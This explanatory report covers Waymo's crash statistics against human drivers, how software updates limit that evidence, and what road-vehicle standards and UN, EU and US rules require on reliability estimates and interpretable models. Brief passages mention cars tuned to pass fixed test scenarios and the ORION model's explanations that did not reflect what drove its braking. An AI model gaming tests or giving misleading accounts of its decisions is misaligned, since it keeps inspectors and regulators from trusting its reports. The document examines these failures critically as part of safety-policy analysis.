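Waymo collected its driverless miles after release, by carrying passengers. *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (CleanTechnica, 2025) gives the total through September 2025 as 127 million. Waymo reports that the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

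| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% is large. The results have also stayed similar as the fleet has grown. In 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, and the figure for 271.3 million miles is 93%.

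Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure, but says it doesn't have enough miles to test deaths separately. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none and a 21% chance of causing at most one.

Waymo calculates these results itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate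 of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of all reportable crashes varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's figures give only weak support to the view, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that its results mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, where Waymo gains least, with 48% fewer injury crashes compared with 96% fewer at intersections. (The rear-end count probably includes cars that ran into a Waymo from behind.) Critics who hold this view also say the comparison is unfair because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. But in a study of insurance claims over 25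 million miles, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021.

The mileage is therefore good evidence that the cars Waymo has been running cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the same streets, and gathering that evidence did not require anyone to interpret the networks.

### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's total pools every version of its software because, the company says, splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. Pooling makes sense for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the current version, the only one passengers ride in.

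Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month. Waymo reported in early 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so each version would cover about 17 million miles. At the present rate, about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury would be expected over that distance. A faulty update that tripled the rate would raise the expected number to only about 0.6, and more than half the time no such crash would happen before the next version arrived. Minor injuries would give an earlier warning. An update that raised their rate by half would lead to about 17 injury crashes in the month instead of 11, which might stand out but could also be chance.

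The more an update changes, the less the old record counts. A new limit on speed near schools probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, but retraining a network can change every weight, and fixing one mistake may introduce another. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that the company repeats its full readiness review, with twelve criteria, before each safety-relevant software update, new area or new vehicle. It then uses crash data to check whether its predictions were right. The company's argument that a new version is safe thus rests on the review, and the miles already driven are evidence that earlier reviews worked.

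Updates cause fewer problems for monitors and proofs. The Perception Simplex guarantee makes no assumption about the learned driver, so it still holds after any change to that driver. Synergistic Simplex would need a new check of the lane detector if retraining altered it. Miao and colleagues' error sets describe one perception system, so a change to that system would require new recordings. A formal proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to run the verifier again after each retraining, but for a small network this may take only minutes.

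We also learn little from miles driven about conditions that the fleet hasn't encountered. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Even a familiar hazard can raise the error rate if it becomes more common. Suppose a detector misreads 0.01% of images in clear weather and 1% in fog. Its overall error rate is about 0.11% if a tenth of its images are foggy and about 0.31% in a city where three tenths are, with no change to the software. If the detector has never been used in fog, the record gives no error rate for it.

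Crash rates also leave out failures that aren't crashes. The stalled Waymo cars that blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout would barely affect a count of injuries per million miles. Philip Koopman, who called the episode an operational failure, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that plays down rare cases and embarrassing traffic jams, according to Infobae.

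## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Waymo wrote its own twelve criteria for releasing new software. Rules set outside the company could go further and require a predictor to report how reliable its outputs are, or require that developers be able to interpret it. None of the main rules for road vehicles requires either outright. Most make a company argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe, and leave the design to its engineers.

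Four of these rules are voluntary standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. The others are an EU regulation and two United Nations texts from June 2026.

| Rule | Reliability estimate | Readable model | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on faults in electronics and software | Not required | Assumes that reviewers can read the code | Voluntary, but common in suppliers' contracts |
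| ISO 21448, on hazards without faults | Not required | Not required | Voluntary |
| UL 4600, on safety cases | Up to the company to justify | Up to the company to justify | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in vehicles | Engineers must manage uncertainty, by any method | Not required | Voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Not required | Not required, but the maker documents the design | Law for fully automated vehicles seeking EU approval |
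| UN Regulation 185 | Not required, but the car must respond when it leaves its operating conditions | Not required | Awaiting the end of an objection period |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Same as Regulation 185 | Same as Regulation 185 | Binds carmakers only once a country adopts it |

### From broken parts to unbroken ones

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in cars. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The grade determines how thoroughly they have to check the software. Salay and Czarnecki found the standard a poor fit for neural networks because reviewers do much of that checking by reading code. The standard doesn't ban such models, because a team may use other methods if it justifies them.

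ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software discarded the woman's tracking history, as its engineers had designed it to. Under the standard, engineers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that expose them, such as low sun in front of a camera. They then try to reduce both known and undiscovered unsafe situations. A reliability estimate is one possible safeguard. It suits the known situations better, because engineers can test whether it drops in low sun but can't run that test on a hazard nobody has thought of.

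UL 4600, a 2020 American standard drafted under Philip Koopman's lead, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. A company could defend a planner whose decisions people can't interpret by pointing to an independent monitor, or a weak reliability estimate by pointing to a second sensor. This flexibility is useful when designs change quickly, but the result depends heavily on how hard the assessor challenges a well-written argument.

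### A standard for AI in vehicles

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that must become a full standard within six years or lapse. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead helps a company build an assurance argument for its own project, and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components.

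It has a clause on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and a chapter on assurance arguments, including how to combine numerical targets with reasoning. One annex covers the gaps in ISO 26262 when it is applied to machine learning. Another covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, a problem that rarely arises with ordinary code. It also requires engineers to re-examine the assurance argument periodically once the car is on the road, and gives guidance on retraining and re-approval.

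According to the document's introduction, ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology without the extra guidance. A small decision tree would be a natural candidate because reviewers can read it much as they read code, so a readable model could mean less paperwork. The document also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned error predictor that decides when the car hands over control needs its own safety argument, just as the detector does.

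### A stop-sign detector on paper

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through an example for the British Standards Institution. The component is a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images. It has to meet three safety requirements:

- detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres
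- report no stop sign in more than 99% of the frames in which there isn't one
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

These are averages over frames, but a car needs to stop at each sign. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 80 metres in four seconds, during which a camera recording ten frames a second captures 40 frames. If the misses are scattered, the detector misses each sign in about two of the 40 frames, and the car still stops. But a detector that missed one sign in 20 in all 40 frames, perhaps because of the same kind of overhanging tree, would also meet the 95% requirement.

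The second requirement permits about one false stop sign every ten seconds, so the car can't react to a single frame. Hawkins leaves the system's architect to decide how many frames must agree. If three in a row were needed and the errors were independent, a false stop would occur about once in 28 hours of driving. But errors aren't always independent, since an advertising board that resembles a stop sign would fool the detector in all three frames.

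Hawkins converts the three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under specified amounts of rain, fog, glare, damage and obstruction. Testers compute average precision by sorting detections by confidence score, so it falls when false detections score higher than correct ones. The target therefore partly rewards failure ranking, but a badly calibrated detector could still pass because only the order of the scores matters.

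The example includes one form of abstention, in which ordinary software can reject an image before it reaches the network because the image is too dark or noisy or the camera is damaged. A rejection can put the car into a safe state, and it does not depend on the network's own confidence. Hawkins also requires engineers to report the conditions in which the network falls short, so that the rest of the car can compensate. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen network met the target up to a haze level of 0.5, but the car could use that limit only if it could measure haze while driving.

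The engineers in the example train many candidate networks, discard those that fail the tests, and choose the best compromise between missed and false signs, but nobody reads the network. They have to justify that their type of model can meet the requirements, whereas Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to justify choosing a less readable type. They also have to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", which is much harder to get by testing the network than by reading it.

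The example also shows that a requirement can appear to be met when it isn't. The 52,000 images came from German roads, and the car was meant for Britain. The team removed images of signs that Britain doesn't use, but the dataset still lacked British signs that don't appear on German roads.

### What has followed ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/TS 5083, a companion document on automated driving, came out in 2025, and ISO describes one of its annexes as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800 may also gain influence through the UN. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks and summarises UN vehicle papers, a UN working group on AI in vehicles has listed 23 risks, including black-box behaviour and distribution shift, and matched them with ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks.

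The group exists because the officials who approve vehicles lack a frame of reference for auditing how a company develops AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. In July 2026 the group asked for another year to submit a formal document, which would move the submission to June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). That document would be guidance, so it could help officials ask manufacturers better questions but would give them no new power to reject a car.

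### What European law tests

In the EU, a manufacturer needs official permission for a vehicle design, called type approval, before it can sell a fully automated vehicle. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force as amended in March 2026. The approval covers only small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of one type a year. Regulation 2026/481 began to lift this limit for automated valet parking, according to kvynlim's *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), a guide on a personal website.

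The tests put the car in driving situations where it has to keep its lane, respond when another vehicle cuts in, avoid people and objects in its way, and not brake hard for something it can safely drive over (European Commission). The last test prevents a manufacturer from passing by making the car brake whenever it is uncertain. A car could pass all the tests without anyone outside the company seeing a confidence score.

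Because the systems are so complex, the regulation requires documents as well as driving tests, to show that the car is free of unreasonable risks to its occupants and other road users (EUR-Lex). In a draft, the European Commission (2021) asked manufacturers to outline the software architecture and explain how they had determined the system's logic. An official could learn from such an outline that a network plans the path and a separate monitor checks it, but not why the network made the car swerve.

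Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, examines how regulators approve self-driving cars whose systems nobody can fully inspect. He identifies three changes from traditional vehicle approval. Regulators restrict where and when the car may drive itself, test its overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its components, and rely on road tests and monitoring after sale. In his view, approval therefore never settles the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the car goes on sale.

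Eriksson is right that the approval tests leave much unresolved, but it's hard to see how they could avoid this. A fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record of deaths is informative, and no approval office can wait that long. Requiring readable models wouldn't remove all the uncertainty either. Eriksson also describes a kind of opacity that comes from how a vehicle interacts with an open environment, and a readable rule for yielding can still cause a traffic jam that nobody foresaw.

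His argument depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, writes that Europe's systems for investigating vehicle software and holding companies to account haven't kept pace with the technology. Avenoso, who heads the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, is discussing cars that still need a driver, but the same institutions would oversee driverless ones.

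The European Commission has presented research on possible warning signs of a crash, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Such measures separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, in records that included 1,402 crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). They can be used without access to the model, but they work only if the car records the distance correctly, and a car that never detected the vehicle ahead may not do so.

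### The limited reach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI to declare how accurate it is and to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. However, the Act exempts products under vehicle type-approval law, including learned braking systems, from nearly all of its duties for high-risk AI. The Commission instead has to take those duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act's transparency duty therefore doesn't apply to a carmaker that sells an uninterpretable driving network, and a similar duty would apply only if vehicle law were amended.

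### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted the same requirements in two votes because two international agreements with partly different members govern vehicle rules.

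UN Regulation 185 belongs to the older agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It is still pending and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In the EU, such regulations can become requirements for type approval or alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

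Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the other agreement, which includes the United States. Each country has to put the regulation into effect through its own process (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). China has told the forum that its national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

Both texts require a safety management system, a set of documented procedures for handling risk across the company. The manufacturer must test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and write a safety case. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report problems, and the car must store safety-relevant data. The benchmark is a competent human driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of the texts by the security company AUTOCRYPT.

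The closest thing to a reliability requirement is a rule about what the car does when it can't continue. Some systems may ask a person in the car to take over, but they must first check that the person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must reach a safe and controlled state. A British paper from September 2026 discusses reasons for such a stop, including collisions, faults, a remote shutdown, leaving the permitted operating conditions and a failed handover (GlobalAutoRegs). A detector's uncertainty about what an object is counts as a reason to stop only if the manufacturer defines it as one of these. In Tempe, the detector's rapidly changing label evidently didn't count as a fault.

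Britain has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. The San Francisco blackout showed the importance of what a car does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, and another British paper suggests possible new requirements for this.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without government approval before sale. NHTSA asked for public comment on the UN draft in the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and is updating its own voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 31, 2027. The 15 possible chapters include one on safety cases and one on remote assistance, but none has explainability or model confidence in its title. American law can still penalise manufacturers whose cars fail to report uncertainty. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA is treating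 late or missing warnings about poor visibility as a possible safety defect.

### Aviation separates the two audiences

Aircraft certifiers face the same problem, and their practices are older and stricter. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues brought together engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies to work out why learned software is hard to certify. They point out that it differs from ordinary software because learning is statistical and because data determine the software's behaviour more than instructions do. Among seven challenges, they list probabilistic assessment and explainability separately, much as the Bosch engineers separated unreliable confidence from incomprehensible behaviour.

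The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability in its guidance on machine learning. One is for the people who develop the system or investigate it after an incident, and the other is for the pilots or controllers who use it, who need information they can act on while they work. EASA also asks for an indication of how reliable an output is. The guidance comes closer than any of the road rules to calling for both interpretability and self-reported reliability, but it is not law, and its 2024 edition covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, not systems that replace the pilot.

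Interpretability is less useful under the road rules, because a passenger in a driverless car can't act on an explanation and a driver who has to take over needs a warning instead. Developers and investigators need the same things in both industries, but the road rules give them recorded data and no right to a model they can understand.

### Should the law require explanations?

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that AI systems be designed to explain how they reach specific decisions from specific inputs, so that identified risks do not recur. The report also warns that manufacturers may tune a car to a fixed set of test scenarios, and it proposes continually changing and randomising them. The warning also supports examining how the car makes decisions, since a car tuned to the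 scenarios will pass them whatever its logic.

In an October 2026 paper to the UN group on automated driving, Japan said that end-to-end systems may respond flexibly and cost less to deploy, because they depend less on detailed maps. But it also said that their decisions are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find (GlobalAutoRegs). If investigators can't find the cause, the company may not fix it and a court may struggle to assign blame.

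The usual objection to requiring interpretability is that rules should govern how a car performs, not which technology it uses. Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the UN rules as technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supported the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules (AAMVA, 2026). A strict interpretability requirement would exclude every neural network that processes camera images, including those in Waymo's cars, which injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets.

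A milder requirement to supply explanations has a different weakness, because a company could meet it with worthless ones. The driving model ORION, for example, generated text that usually matched its braking, but the meaning of the text didn't affect the driving. An inspector who compared the text with the braking would have approved it. The International Transport Forum quotes an international definition of explainability that refers to the factors that influence a system's results. ORION's text didn't reveal those factors, but an inspector can't tell that by reading it.

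The law could instead require a manufacturer to show by experiment that when it changes the cause named in an explanation, the car's behaviour changes accordingly, as researchers did when they altered the written reasoning of driving models. A still narrower duty would be to record what the system detected and predicted along with its path. Investigators in Tempe relied on such a record. The UN rules already require cars to store safety-relevant data, so this duty would add items to the data stored, although a single network that produces no list of objects would have to start producing one.

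The governments involved haven't agreed on an approach. Japan wants the UN group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a company's internal processes, such as how it manages data and controls changes, partly to avoid technical tests and the re-approval of every updated model. The UN group expects draft amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).
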